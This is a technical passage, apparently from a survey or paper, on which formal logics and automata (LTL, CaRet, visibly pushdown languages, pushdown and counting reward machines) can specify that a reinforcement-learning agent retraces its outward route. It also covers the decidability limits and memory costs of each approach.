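To see why, write 0 for a lap through a in the ring and 1 for a lap through b, and consider the trace

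0ᵖ 1ᵖ t 0ᵖ 1ᵖ t

in which each lap occurs p times in a row. In any context-free set, every sufficiently long trace contains a stretch of at most p symbols, for some fixed p, with one or two pieces that we can delete together without leaving the set. In this trace, a stretch of p symbols is too short to reach both blocks of 0s or both blocks of 1s. The deletion therefore either removes a t or shortens a block in one trip without shortening the matching block in the other. Both leave a trace that breaks the requirement, so the set is not context-free.

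A stack returns the most recent item first, which suits retracing a path backward but not repeating it in its original order. A queue returns the oldest item first, so it would work for repeating the path. Two integer counters would also work, because machines with two or more counters can simulate any computer program, as Varricchione and colleagues note. In the corridor, the order carries no information, so one counter is enough for both tasks.

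### Retracing without a marked turning point

In the treasure task, the treasure marks the moment when the agent must start going back. Now suppose the agent may turn round wherever it likes and nothing in the trace records that it has done so. The acceptable traces are then those that read the same forwards and backwards, such as

s a s b s a s

A context-free grammar can define this set, but a deterministic automaton with one stack cannot recognise it. Roughly, the trace above is already complete, and to confirm this the automaton has to take the first half off its stack and compare it with the second. But the trace may continue, for instance as

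s a s b s a s a s b s a s

where the turning point comes later and the removed labels are needed again. A nondeterministic automaton avoids the problem because it accepts if any choice of turning point works. A program that has to pay out rewards during the run cannot make use of such choices. The designer can avoid the difficulty by giving the agent a "turn back" action that appears in the trace.

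### What do robot engineers ask for?

In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues collected 245 movement requirements from 306 papers in four robotics venues and condensed them into 22 reusable patterns, each with an LTL template. None of the patterns requires a robot to retrace its route.

The rules about visited and unvisited cells are close to two of these patterns. "Future avoidance" keeps a robot out of a place after some event, and "past avoidance" keeps it out until some condition has held. With t as the event, future avoidance is

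G(t → G ¬c)

which is the negation of F(t ∧ F c). The rule "only through cells already visited" is therefore equivalent to

G(t → G ¬c) ∨ (¬t U c)

for every c, and the second half is the template for past avoidance, applied to t. For "no cell used before", the second half is ¬c U t, the same template applied to c. The tool that accompanies the catalogue can join patterns with "and" and "or", so an engineer could assemble both rules from existing parts. A possible use for the second kind appears in the paper, which mentions a cleaning robot that avoids places it has already cleaned.

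Menghi and colleagues also tested the catalogue on 436 requirements written for two robot-programming tools, and could express 370 of them. In this count, past avoidance occurs 60 times, future avoidance 48 times, and patrolling named places in a strict order once. This last pattern, described on the catalogue's page at TU Wien, forbids, for example, returning to the first place before visiting the second. LTL can express it because the designer writes the order into the formula, whereas in retracing the agent chooses the order during the run.

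The English description of one pattern, "fair visit", does involve an unlimited count, since the numbers of visits to the places in a set may differ by at most one. If this refers to the totals at the end of a mission, no finite automaton can check it, for the same reason as in the corridor. The LTL template instead forbids the robot from returning to a place before visiting the next one in the set. In one of the catalogue's sample traces, the robot visits the first place twice before it reaches the second. The paper presents this trace as fair, and it fits the English description, but the template rejects it. None of the 436 requirements used this pattern.

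These counts are weak evidence that nobody wants exact retracing. Almost all of the 436 requirements come from users of the tool Spectra, which accepts only part of LTL, and Menghi and colleagues acknowledge that this affects which patterns are common. People who write for such a tool have little reason to record a requirement that it cannot handle. ArduPilot's engineers did want a vehicle to retrace its path, and they wrote a program to do it.

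The test also shows how often the wording allows different readings. Two authors read each requirement, and at least one of them found an ambiguity in 102 requirements. For another 156, neither saw an ambiguity, but they chose different patterns. Together, these two groups make up 59 percent of the requirements.

In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) still use the catalogue, in a system that translates spoken-style instructions into LTL on a robot's own hardware. One version of the system answers a fixed set of questions about the instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid a place, and combines the corresponding patterns. Another builds a formula symbol by symbol. Both always produce a well-formed formula, and a translation counts as correct if it is equivalent to what the user meant. No LTL formula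 is equivalent to exact retracing without a deadline, so such a system could only return a formula for something else, perhaps one of the neighbouring versions, and the user could not tell from the syntax that it was wrong.

### The versions compared

In this table, m is the number of cells and H is the deadline for reaching the target. The first four rows assume a fixed, finite map, and the remaining rows give the weakest formalism that suffices on maps where routes branch.

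| Version | Weakest formalism | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return only through visited cells | LTL | One short conjunct per cell; a deterministic automaton needs a state for every possible set of visited cells |
| Return through no cell used before | LTL | One short conjunct per cell; a deterministic automaton may need exponentially many states |
| Retrace exactly, reaching the target within H steps | LTL | Formula length of order mH³; an automaton needs a state for every outward route |
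| Retrace with loops cut out | LTL | One conjunct per ordered pair of neighbouring cells; a deterministic automaton needs a state for every loop-free route |
| Retrace exactly, with repeats and no deadline | Deterministic automaton with one stack | Memory that grows with the outward walk |
| Return by any route except the one taken | Deterministic automaton with one stack | Memory that grows with the outward walk |
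| Retrace exactly, with one rule for mazes of every size | Deterministic automaton with one stack, reading moves | Memory that grows with the outward walk |
| Retrace exactly, with no marked turning point | Nondeterministic automaton with one stack | The automaton must try every possible turning point |
| Repeat the route in the same order | Beyond context-free; a queue or two counters are enough | Memory that grows with the first trip, read from the oldest item |

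## What would a logic need in order to state the requirement?

To state exact retracing, a logic must pair each position before the target with the position equally far after it, which it cannot do using only the order of positions. Formulas could calculate a position's partner by adding positions, or the trace itself could include links between partners. Addition is the more obvious choice, but it makes some basic questions about specifications impossible to answer by computer.

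### A formula with addition

Number the positions of a finite trace 0, 1, 2 and so on, and call the final one "last". Let same(x, y) mean that the agent is in the same cell at positions x and y, which on a fixed map is a disjunction over all cells. If formulas may add positions, the retracing requirement fits on one line:

∃z (t(z) ∧ ∀x (x < z → ¬t(x)) ∧ last = z + z ∧ ∀x ∀y (x < z ∧ x + y = z + z → same(x, y)))

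Here z is the moment when the agent first reaches the target. If x + y = z + z, then x is as far before z as y is after it. In the trace s a t a s, z is 2 and last is 4, so the formula requires position 0 to match position 4 and position 1 to match position 3, and both pairs do. In s a s a t a s, z is 4 but last is 6 instead of the required 8, so the formula is false.

The grammar for the treasure task uses moves as labels, with a separate label for the treasure in the middle. Using these labels, we can replace same(x, y) with "the moves at x and y are opposites", which gives a single formula for mazes of every size.

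Addition also lets the logic state other properties from the previous sections. Wolper's property, "p holds at every even moment", becomes ∀x p(x + x). For a robot that must repeat its route in the same order, as in w t w t, the partner of x is x + z + 1.

However, addition compares positions in the trace, and not every position is a move. Suppose the robot may wait at any time without affecting whether it has retraced its route. The formula above would require it to wait again at the mirror-image moments on the way back. In *First-Order Expressibility of Languages with Neutral Letters*, Barrington, Immerman and colleagues proved a result about sets of traces with a label like "wait", which can be inserted or deleted anywhere without changing whether a trace is acceptable. If first-order logic can define such a set using addition, it can also define it using order alone. Retracing with free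 pauses is not regular, so order alone cannot define it, and neither can any formula with addition.

### Why addition makes satisfiability undecidable

A program can easily check the formula against one finished trace by trying every choice of x, y and z. It is harder to answer questions about the formulas themselves, such as whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace makes it true. Designers want to test satisfiability to find specifications that contradict themselves and to compare specifications, since φ implies ψ exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable.

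In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave a procedure that decides every first-order statement about the natural numbers with addition. But a formula about traces also refers to labels, each of which can hold at any set of positions, and adding even one label makes the theory undecidable. Horbach, Voigt and Weidenbach (2017), in *The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable*, trace this combination back to Hilary Putnam, who discussed it as an undecidable theory in 1957. They show that it remains undecidable even when restricted to formulas that use only "for every" and never "there is".

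The proof uses machines with two counters. Each line of such a machine's program adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter (or jumps to another line if that counter is 0), or halts. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts.

Horbach and colleagues write a machine's run as a trace of 0s and 1s, with one block for each step. A block that starts at position x contains the number of the current program line, then the first counter from position 2x and the second from 3x. The next block starts at 4x. Each counter is a short marker followed by as many 1s as its value, and the blocks grow quickly enough that the counters always fit.

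If the 1s for the first counter end at position y, its value is y − 2x − 3, where the 3 allows for the marker. Suppose the current line adds 1 to it. In the next block the first counter starts at 8x, so its 1s must end at

8x + 3 + (y − 2x − 3) + 1 = 6x + y + 1

For example, if x is 10 and the counter is 2, then y is 25, and the next row of 1s must end at position 86. A formula can state this rule because 6x can be written as x + x + x + x + x + x. With one such rule for each outcome of each program line, plus a few for the layout, the formula forces the trace to record the machine's run. We then add the condition that the machine never halts. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine runs for ever, so a program that decided satisfiability would also decide halting. For finite traces, we would instead require the run to end by halting.

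Halpern (1991), in *Presburger arithmetic with unary predicates is Π11 complete*, showed that deciding which formulas are true on all infinite traces is Π11-complete. This is harder than undecidability alone implies, because no system of proof rules can derive all of these formulas without also deriving formulas that are false on some trace.

A logic can also go beyond LTL by letting formulas define patterns recursively and join them end to end. The corridor's rule P → s a P a s is then itself a specification. One such logic is fixpoint logic with chop, where "chop" means joining. Leucker and Sánchez point out that it can express non-regular sets, but that its satisfiability problem is also undecidable.

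### Putting the links into the trace

Computer programs have a matching problem very similar to the maze's. If procedure A calls B and B calls C, then C must finish before B, and B before A. The most recent call is the first to return, just as the last step out is the first to retrace. *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns* (Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan, 2004) introduced the logic CaRet to express specifications such as "if p holds when a procedure is called, then q holds when it returns". LTL cannot express this, because calls can nest to any depth.

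CaRet tags every position in a trace as a call, a return or internal. A call links to the first later return with equally many calls and returns in between, as an opening bracket pairs with its closing bracket. Alur, Arenas and colleagues (2008), in *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words*, call a trace with these links a nested word. The links never cross, and some calls or returns may have no partner.

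CaRet keeps the operators of LTL and adds an "abstract next", which we write as J, for "jump". At a call, J φ holds if the call has a matching return and φ holds at that return.

To use CaRet in the maze, we label each position with a move. We tag the outward moves as calls, including the one that enters the target, and the homeward moves as returns. Once the episode has finished, the internal label "over" repeats for ever. The core of the requirement is then

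- G((call ∧ up) → J down)
- G((call ∧ down) → J up)
- G((call ∧ left) → J right)
- G((call ∧ right) → J left)
- G(call → J return)

The fifth formula comes from the CaRet paper, where it means that every call must return. Here it follows from the other four, because J down is false at a call with no matching return. We would need it if we used the weaker condition ¬J ¬down, which requires the matching return, if there is one, to be "down".

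These formulas reject an agent that never reaches the target or stops before it is home. They accept one that gets home and keeps walking, as in up, down, down, because the extra return has no call to violate a condition. We can rule this out by adding

J X over

which applies to the first position and requires the return that matches the first move to be the last move of the episode. The logics of Alur, Arenas and colleagues also have an operator that jumps backward from a return to its call, so they can state directly that every return has one.

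Suppose the agent goes up and right to the target, then left and down.

| Position | Move | Tag | Where J leads | Move required there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | call | 4 | down |
| 2 | right, entering the target | call | 3 | left |
| 3 | left | return | | |
| 4 | down | return | | |

Both required moves are in place, and "over" follows position 4, so the formula holds. If the agent instead goes home by moving down and then left, it walks around a square back to its starting point, but J leads from "up" at position 1 to "left" at position 4, so the formula does not hold.

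We can tag pauses as internal so that the links skip them, and do the same for every failed move, such as a collision with a wall. In the treasure task of Varricchione and colleagues, the label records the direction the agent chose, whether or not it moved. Without the internal tag, if the agent tried to move up into a wall, a checker that matches these labels would require a "down" on the way back, which could take the agent off its route.

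### Visibly pushdown languages

Besides shortening the formulas, the tags can determine when an automaton uses its stack. In *Visibly Pushdown Languages*, Alur and Madhusudan (2005) study automata with one stack, where this depends only on the incoming label. A call adds one symbol to the stack, a return removes one, and any other label leaves the stack unchanged. A set of traces is a visibly pushdown language if such an automaton recognises it under some fixed division of the labels into these three groups.

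The four plain moves do not qualify, whichever division we choose. Consider an agent that walks n steps up to the target and n steps down again:

1. "Up" must be a call. Otherwise the stack would contain at most one symbol at the target, and the automaton could not distinguish all the possible values of n.
2. By the same argument, "down" must be a call, because on another map the agent walks down to the target and comes back up.
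3. If both are calls, the automaton never removes anything on the way home. It can then use only its finite state to check the return, and the pigeonhole argument applies.

An "up" must add to the stack on the way out and remove from it on the way home. One extra bit, which records whether the agent has reached the target, is enough to distinguish the two cases. With this bit, the four moves become eight labels, four calls and four returns. A two-state automaton can calculate the bit during the run by switching state when the agent enters the target.

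Alur and Madhusudan prove that any context-free set becomes a visibly pushdown language if we tag each label with what the stack should do. But the right tags are not always available during the run. If nothing marks the turning point, as in one version in the previous section, the correct tag for a move may depend on how the trace continues.

The pushdown reward machines of Varricchione and colleagues can work with the plain moves because their use of the stack may also depend on the machine's state. Tags are still useful because they make specifications easier to combine and compare. Alur and Madhusudan give the following properties, where "inclusion" means that every trace that meets one specification also meets another.

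| Class of sets | Closed under "or" | Closed under "and" | Closed under "not" | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Yes | Yes | Yes | Decidable |
| Visibly pushdown, with the same tags | Yes | Yes | Yes | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | No | No | Yes | Undecidable |
| Context-free | Yes | No | No | Undecidable |

Two visibly pushdown automata that read the same tags always add and remove stack symbols at the same moments. A single stack of paired symbols can therefore replace their two stacks, so two requirements can be joined with "and". Without shared tags, one automaton might add a symbol when the other removes one.

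Every regular set is visibly pushdown under any division of the labels, so a designer can combine exact retracing with any LTL formula. The walks that a map allows also form a regular set, so a program can combine the map with the retracing requirement and test whether any trace satisfies both. If the map has one-way doors, for instance, this test determines whether there is any outward route that the agent could retrace. The test takes time polynomial in the size of the resulting automaton. Testing inclusion, which means checking whether every trace in one set is also in another, is harder and can take exponential time.

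Visibly pushdown languages also have a logical description that isolates what LTL was missing. Alur and Madhusudan add one relation to monadic second-order logic, μ(x, y), which means that y is the return matching the call x. The logic, which could define only regular sets before, then defines exactly the visibly pushdown languages. For retracing, the first-order part is enough, because the main condition is simply

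∀x ∀y (μ(x, y) → the moves at x and y are opposites)

Alur, Arenas and colleagues prove a counterpart of Kamp's theorem for nested words. Their nested word temporal logic (NWTL) can express every property of these words that first-order logic can. They believe that CaRet cannot, but this appears difficult to prove. An algorithm can always determine whether an NWTL formula is satisfiable, though it can take exponential time.

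Links of this kind cannot replace addition everywhere. Repeating a route in the same order requires linking the first move of one trip to the first move of the next, the second to the second, and so on. These links would cross, which nested words do not allow.

### Why stored values, clocks and comparisons between traces do not help

Adding hidden labels to LTL is also not enough, because retracing is not a regular property. With these labels, a formula can have the form "there is a way to mark some positions with q such that …". According to *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025), the extended logic expresses all regular trace properties and is equivalent to monadic second-order logic, which cannot express non-regular ones.

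A more promising idea is to store the current cell and compare it with a later one. *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* describes an operator ↓ that stores the value at the current position in a register, and a test ↑ that is true at a later position with the same value. On a finite map this is only an abbreviation. In the corridor, ↓φ means

(s ∧ φₛ) ∨ (a ∧ φₐ) ∨ (t ∧ φₜ)

where φₛ is φ with its test replaced by "the agent is in s", and likewise for the other two. Repeating this for every register produces an ordinary LTL formula, which cannot express retracing.

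Registers do help with maps of unlimited size, for which LTL has no single formula even if the route is free of loops. Suppose each cell has its own value and the agent visits no cell twice on either trip. With two registers, we can write

(↓₁ X ↓₂ F(t ∧ F(↑₂ ∧ X ↑₁))) U t

For each outward step from one cell to the next, this formula requires the reverse step on the way back. Together with a condition that the trace ends at s, it expresses retracing for these routes on every map. The drawback is again serious, since *Alternating register automata on finite words and trees* (2012) reports that satisfiability is undecidable with more than one register.

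Clocks have a similar limit. Timed logics can measure how long ago something happened and compare that time with a constant, as in "within 5 steps". If each move takes one unit of time and the largest constant in the formula is K, a checker only needs to distinguish the clock values 0 to K and "more than K", so its memory is finite. A logic that could also compare the duration of the outward trip with that of the return could express the requirement in the corridor, but not in the ring, where different routes can have the same length. It would also reintroduce a form of addition.

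HyperLTL is a logic for comparing several traces, for example to check that two runs of a program with different secret inputs look the same to an outsider. Its formulas can have the form "for every trace π there is a trace π′ such that …". *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) defines "next" and "until" so that they move along all the traces together, which means a formula always compares the traces at the same position. Retracing requires comparing different positions of one trace, so using one trace for the way out and another for the way back is not enough.

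HyperLTL cannot express the retracing requirement. Suppose a HyperLTL formula were true of a set of traces exactly when every trace in the set retraces its route. If the set contains only one trace, every "for every trace" and "there is a trace" in the formula refers to that trace, so we can delete these phrases and get an ordinary LTL formula. That formula would express the retracing requirement, but no LTL formula can.

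*A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2021) relaxes the restriction to equal positions by giving each trace a pointer that can advance at its own speed. All the pointers start at position 0 and move forward. This works for comparing two trips in the same order, but checking that someone returned the way they came would require one pointer to move backward.

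## How can a machine with a stack or counters check the return?

A program that rewards an agent reads the trace as it grows and cannot go back over it. To check the return, it must store the outward route and then read it in reverse. A stack does this directly. Integer counters can do it by encoding the whole route as one number, which grows exponentially with the length of the route.

### The parts of a pushdown reward machine

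A pushdown reward machine is a reward machine with one stack. Varricchione and colleagues define it by eight parts, ⟨U, u₀, F, Σ, Γ, Z, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the starting state, and F is the set of final states, in which the machine stops.
- Σ is the set of labels that the machine can read.
- Γ is the set of symbols that it can store, and Z is the one symbol on the stack at the start.
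- δᵤ is the transition function. From the current state, the incoming label and the top symbol of the stack, it determines the next state and a string of symbols that replaces the top one.
- δᵣ is the reward function, which assigns a number to the same three inputs.

The machine can both add and remove stack symbols by replacing the top one. To store "up" when z is on top, it replaces z with "up z", and to remove z, it replaces z with the empty string. The machine may also make silent transitions, which read no label. To keep the machine deterministic, any combination of state and top symbol that allows a silent transition must not also allow a transition that reads a label.

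### The maze machine step by step

The grammar for the treasure task has two lines, in which t stands for the treasure, x for the starting point and the bar for "or":

S → P x

P → up P down | down P up | left P right | right P left | t

For an agent that goes up and right to the treasure and then retraces its route, the grammar produces the trace in four steps:

S ⇒ P x ⇒ up P down x ⇒ up right P left down x ⇒ up right t left down x

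The machine for this grammar has four states, which we call "out", "back", "done" and "failed". Its labels are sets, so the label of a move into the treasure contains both a direction and t.

- In "out", the machine adds each move to the stack. A move that enters the treasure also takes it to "back".
- In "back", it removes the top symbol at each move. If the move is the opposite of that symbol, the reward is 0 and the machine stays in "back", unless the move enters the starting point. In that case the reward is 1 and the machine goes to "done".
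- Any other move in "back" gives a reward of −1 and leads to "failed".

The table follows the same route, with the top of the stack on the left and # for the initial symbol.

| Move | Label | State afterwards | Stack afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | out | # | |
| 1 | {up} | out | up # | 0 |
| 2 | {right, t} | back | right up # | 0 |
| 3 | {left} | back | up # | 0 |
| 4 | {down, x} | done | # | 1 |

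If the agent goes down at move 3, the machine gives −1 and stops, because the top symbol is "right", whose opposite is "left". The agent could still have reached its starting point by going left next, but it would have returned along the other two sides of a square.

### Why the machine must check that its stack is empty

The published diagram gives the reward of 1 when the agent enters the starting point, without testing whether any moves remain on the stack. This matters when the outward route passes through the start. Suppose the corridor runs from s on the left to t on the right, and the agent walks s a s a t. Its moves are right, left, right and right, so the stack at t is

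right right left right #

The agent now moves left twice and enters s. Both moves match, so the machine gives a reward of 1, although two moves are still on the stack. It has accepted s a s a t a s, in which the agent makes two laps out and only one back.

The diagram does not cover this route because it has no transition for an outward move that re-enters the start. The error appears if a designer adds one in the obvious way, by storing the move like any other.

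We can fix this by marking the bottom of the stack with a symbol, #, as Varricchione and colleagues do for a different task in an appendix to their preprint. In the maze machine, we can drop the test for x and add a silent transition from "back" to "done", with reward 1, that applies when # is on top. The agent has then undone every recorded move, so it is at the starting point if the record is accurate.

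### The combined decision process

With an ordinary reward machine, the reward is Markov in the pair of environment state and machine state. A pushdown reward machine's reward can also depend on the stack, so a state of the combined process is a triple ⟨s, u, ζ⟩, where s is the environment's state, u is the machine's state and ζ is the whole content of the stack.

When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability p(s′ | s, a). The machine is deterministic, so the label of that step determines the new machine state and stack, and all the randomness comes from the environment. Once the machine reaches a final state, its state and stack no longer change.

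The combined process has infinitely many states even in the three-cell corridor. An agent in cell a after one lap is in a different state than after two or three laps, because its stack is different.

The value of a state is the largest expected discounted total that the agent can obtain from it. With infinitely many states, these values might conceivably be infinite, or a method for approximating them might never converge. Varricchione and colleagues explain why neither happens. The reward depends only on the machine's state, the label and the top symbol, and there are finitely many combinations of these. Some number R therefore bounds the size of every reward, however deep the stack is, and no total can exceed

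R + γR + γ²R + … = R / (1 − γ)

The standard update converges to the true values from any bounded initial guess. Each round replaces the guess for every state with the highest expected value, over all actions, of the reward plus γ times the guessed value of the next state. If two guesses differ by at most D in every state, the updated guesses differ by at most γD. The update leaves the true values unchanged, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce the error to at most about half a percent of its original size. This argument does not depend on the number of states, although no computer could complete even one round over infinitely many of them.

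### Counting reward automata

Researchers added counters to reward machines before they added stacks. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward machine a fixed number of counters, each holding a non-negative integer. The machine chooses a transition based on its state, the label and which counters are 0. The transition then adds a fixed integer, possibly negative, to each counter. Because the machine can only test whether a counter is 0, it has to count down to distinguish 5 from 6.

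One counter is enough for the corridor. With cells as labels, the machine works as follows:

- In "out", each a adds 1 to the counter, and t leads to "back".
- In "back", each a subtracts 1. An s leads to "done" with reward 1 if the counter is 0, and otherwise changes nothing. A second t leads to "failed".

On the path s a s a t a s a s, the counter reaches 2 on the way out. It falls to 1 when the agent first reaches s after t, so an agent that stops there gets no reward. It falls to 0 the second time, and the machine gives the reward.

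A stack can do anything that one counter can. In the preprint, Varricchione and colleagues represent a counter value of n with n copies of a single symbol above the stack's bottom marker. Adding to the counter means adding copies, and the counter is 0 when the marker is on top. Subtracting m takes m silent transitions, since the machine can remove only one symbol at a time.

Patrick Fischer proved in 1966 that the converse fails. The ring of four cells shows why. Suppose a machine has one counter and ten states, and each label raises the counter by at most 1. After k laps, or 2k labels, the counter has at most 2k + 1 possible values, so there are at most 10(2k + 1) combinations of state and value. After eight laps there are at most 170 combinations but 256 different outward walks. At least two walks must therefore leave the machine with the same state and counter value, so it cannot require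 a different return for each.

A machine with two counters can check some things that a machine with a single stack cannot. In one of Bester and colleagues' tasks, a robot in an office collects all the mail, makes one coffee for each person who has mail, and then delivers everything. The amount of mail varies between episodes. A machine with one stack could compare the number of letters with the number of coffees, but its stack would be empty by the time the deliveries began. A machine with two counters can keep both totals, and it needs only three states before it finishes. A reward machine for the same task needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counter values, so it grows with the largest amount of mail allowed.

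### Storing a route as a number

To check a return where routes branch, a counter machine must record the order of the moves. Varricchione and colleagues do this for the treasure task by treating the route as a number in base 4. They code up, down, left and right as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and at step i they add 4ⁱ times the code of the move. If we number the steps from 0, the route "up, right, right" becomes

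0 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 16 = 60

Twenty moves to the right give 4²⁰ − 1, or about 1.1 × 10¹².

This number does not record the route's length. "Up" and "up, up" both give 0, and "right" and "right, up" both give 3. The paper's account of the encoding mentions no separate record of the length, but the machine could hardly work without one. To add 4ⁱ at the correct step, it must keep track of i, which has no upper limit. Its finite set of states cannot hold this information, so a counter must. For example, a counter that holds the next power of 4 will be at 4 after "up" and at 16 after "up, up".

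The ambiguity would be harmless anyway for complete outward routes in one fixed maze. Two routes share a number only if one is the other followed by extra "up" moves. The longer route would then have reached the treasure where the shorter one ends, so the outward trip would have ended there.

A standard construction avoids the ambiguity and needs only two counters, one for the route and one for intermediate results. The route counter starts at 1, and a move with code d changes its value from c to 4c + d. For "up, right" the values are

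1 → 4 × 1 + 0 = 4 → 4 × 4 + 3 = 19

To reverse this, the machine divides by 4. Since 19 = 4 × 4 + 3, the last move was "right", so the agent must go left. Since 4 = 4 × 1 + 0, the move before that was "up", so the agent must go down. A value of 1 means no moves remain. The leading 1 marks the length, so "up" now gives 4 and "up, up" gives 16.

The machine has no instruction for multiplying or dividing. To multiply by 4, it uses silent transitions to repeatedly subtract 1 from the first counter and add 4 to the second, until the first counter is 0. Before the twentieth move of a route, the first counter is at least 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion. At a million transitions a second, recording that move would take more than three days, whereas a machine with a stack records it in one transition.

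The usual proof that two counters can carry out any computation starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It represents the tape as two stacks, one for each side of the reading head, and each stack as a number. It stores several numbers in one counter as the exponents in a product such as 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ, and uses the other counter for the arithmetic. If a were the number for a twenty-move route, this product would have at least 330 billion digits.

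This generality also makes specifications harder to test. An algorithm can determine whether any trace earns the reward when the machine has a single stack, but no algorithm can do so for every machine with two counters.

### How much larger does the policy become?

Varricchione and colleagues compare stacks and counters by the size of the table that stores a policy. A policy that depends on the whole stack needs a separate entry for each possible combination of environment state, machine state and stack contents.

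Suppose an episode has n steps, a transition adds at most m symbols to the stack, and at most e silent transitions in a row add symbols. The stack then never holds more than L = nm(e + 1) symbols. With g different symbols, the number of possible contents is

1 + g + g² + … + gᴸ = (gᴸ⁺¹ − 1) / (g − 1)

which is exponential in n. In the maze, g is 4, m is 1 and e is 0, leaving aside the marker at the bottom. For 20 steps, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹² contents. If g is 1, the stack is no more than a counter, and the number of contents is only L + 1, or 21.

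A counter machine can simulate any pushdown machine by using one combination of counter values for each stack content, so the same upper bound applies. Counters cannot always improve on this bound, as the paper shows with marked palindromes, each of which is a string of 0s and 1s followed by a marker and then the same string reversed.

By the pigeonhole argument, each of the 2ⁿ strings of length n needs its own configuration (a combination of state and counter values) before the marker arrives. The policy table therefore grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ, however many counters the machine has. A machine designed for a known limit of n steps could use only about 2^(n/2) configurations by giving up once more than half the steps had passed without a marker, since no correct ending would fit in the remaining steps.

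This lower bound also applies to stacks, because a stack needs different contents for each string. But a stack's top symbol alone determines which move must come next, whereas with the route stored as a number, the next move depends on the whole number. A top-k policy, which sees only the top k symbols, can therefore be far smaller, and k = 1 is enough for the maze.

Counters do not always need this many configurations. For a string of 0s followed by equally many 1s, which is the corridor's problem in another form, the number of configurations grows only in proportion to n for both machines. Varricchione and colleagues conclude that designers should choose between stacks and counters case by case.

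Bester and colleagues keep the combined process finite by limiting episodes to H steps. They take H times the largest increment as an upper limit for each counter. This limit is correct if the machine makes one transition per step, as it does for the corridor, but silent transitions can take a counter far beyond it. With 20 steps and a largest increment of 4, the limit would be 80, but a 20-move route can require a counter value above 10¹².

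### Other extensions of reward machines

Some extensions add structure to reward machines without adding unlimited memory. In 2023, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proposed hierarchies of reward machines, in which one machine can call another, as a program calls a procedure. If calls could nest to any depth, they would be enough for retracing. A machine could respond to "up" by calling itself to handle the rest of the outward trip, then require "down" when that call ended, which is how the grammar works.

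However, as Varricchione and colleagues point out, the hierarchies exclude this. No machine may call itself, directly or through others, and some machines may make no calls, so a chain of calls cannot be longer than the number of machines. With three machines of ten states each, a chain can have at most 10³ + 10² + 10 = 1,110 combinations of states for any fixed order of calls. A single finite automaton could keep track of all of them, so the pigeonhole argument applies.

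First-order reward machines, which Ardon and colleagues proposed in 2025, label their transitions with formulas of first-order logic. The formulas allow richer conditions on the events of a single step, but the machine still has only finitely many states, so it also cannot check whether the agent retraced its path.

Recursive reinforcement learning, from Hahn and colleagues in 2022, is more closely related to the pushdown machine. It puts the recursion into the environment, which consists of several decision processes that can call one another. The record of unfinished calls is a stack, so the method can represent deterministic context-free tasks. Hahn and colleagues mentioned context-free reward machines as a possible application but did not work out the connection formally.

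### Should the machine record actions or cells?

The maze machine can store a move that never happened, because its labels record the direction the agent chose even when the agent walks into a wall. Only the labels for the treasure and the starting point require the agent to have changed cells.

A map of six cells shows what can go wrong. It has no inner walls, the agent starts at s, and the treasure is at t:

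| | | |
|---|---|---|
| p | q | t |
| s | v | w |

The agent goes up to p and right to q. It then tries to go up again, hits the outer wall and stays at q, and finally goes right to t. The stack is

right up right up #

To retrace its route, the agent should go left to q, left to p and down to s. But at the second move, the top symbol on the stack is "up" because of the collision, so the machine allows only "down" and gives −1 for going left.

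Suppose the agent instead goes left to q, down to v and left to s. All three moves match the stack, so the machine as published gives the full reward of 1, even though the agent returned through v, a cell it had never visited. The test for an empty stack does not solve the problem, because the agent can remove the one "up" still on the stack at s by trying to go down into the wall below.

With discounting, the agent has no reason to bump into the wall deliberately here, because a direct trip earns the same reward sooner. But an agent that is still exploring will hit walls by accident, and in an environment with random slips, it may choose "up" and move right. In both cases, the machine stores the wrong move.

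The simplest correction is to change the labelling function. It has access to the cells before and after each step, so it can output the direction the agent actually moved, or a pause that leaves the stack unchanged if the agent did not move. The machine still needs only four direction symbols and the bottom marker, and it still works for every maze.

Another option is to record cells. On the way out, the machine stores each cell before t, and on the way back it compares each cell that the agent enters with the top of the stack. After s a s a t, the stack is

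a s a s #

and the agent must visit those cells in that order. This also works on maps where moves have no natural opposites, such as a network of rooms connected by numbered doors. The drawback is that each map needs its own set of symbols, and a 20×20 grid without walls needs 399 of them, one for every cell except t, plus the bottom marker.

Both corrections make the machine count a slip on the way home as a wrong turn, even when the agent chose the right action. This suits a rescuer who must stay on safe ground, because the danger depends on where the rescuer goes, not on the action it chose.

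## How much memory does the agent need, and can its best behaviour be computed?

The checker needs unlimited memory because it has to assess every route an agent might take. The agent can choose a route that is easy to retrace, so in the corridor it needs only one bit of memory to succeed every time. If moves can go wrong, the agent no longer fully controls its route. Even then, it needs to see only the top symbol of the checker's stack, and a finite set of equations gives its best behaviour. Other context-free objectives can be much harder, and for some, no algorithm can compute the best result.

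### No memory and one bit

In the corridor, a stationary policy goes from a to t with some fixed probability p and to s with probability 1 − p, whether or not the agent has already been to t.

The outward walk has n laps if the agent turns back at a n − 1 times and then goes on to t, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p. To retrace that walk, the agent must choose s at each of its next n visits to a, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The checker then ends the episode. The agent therefore makes n laps and retraces them with probability p(1 − p)²ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all n gives a geometric series:

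p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)³ + p(1 − p)⁵ + … = p(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − p)²) = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

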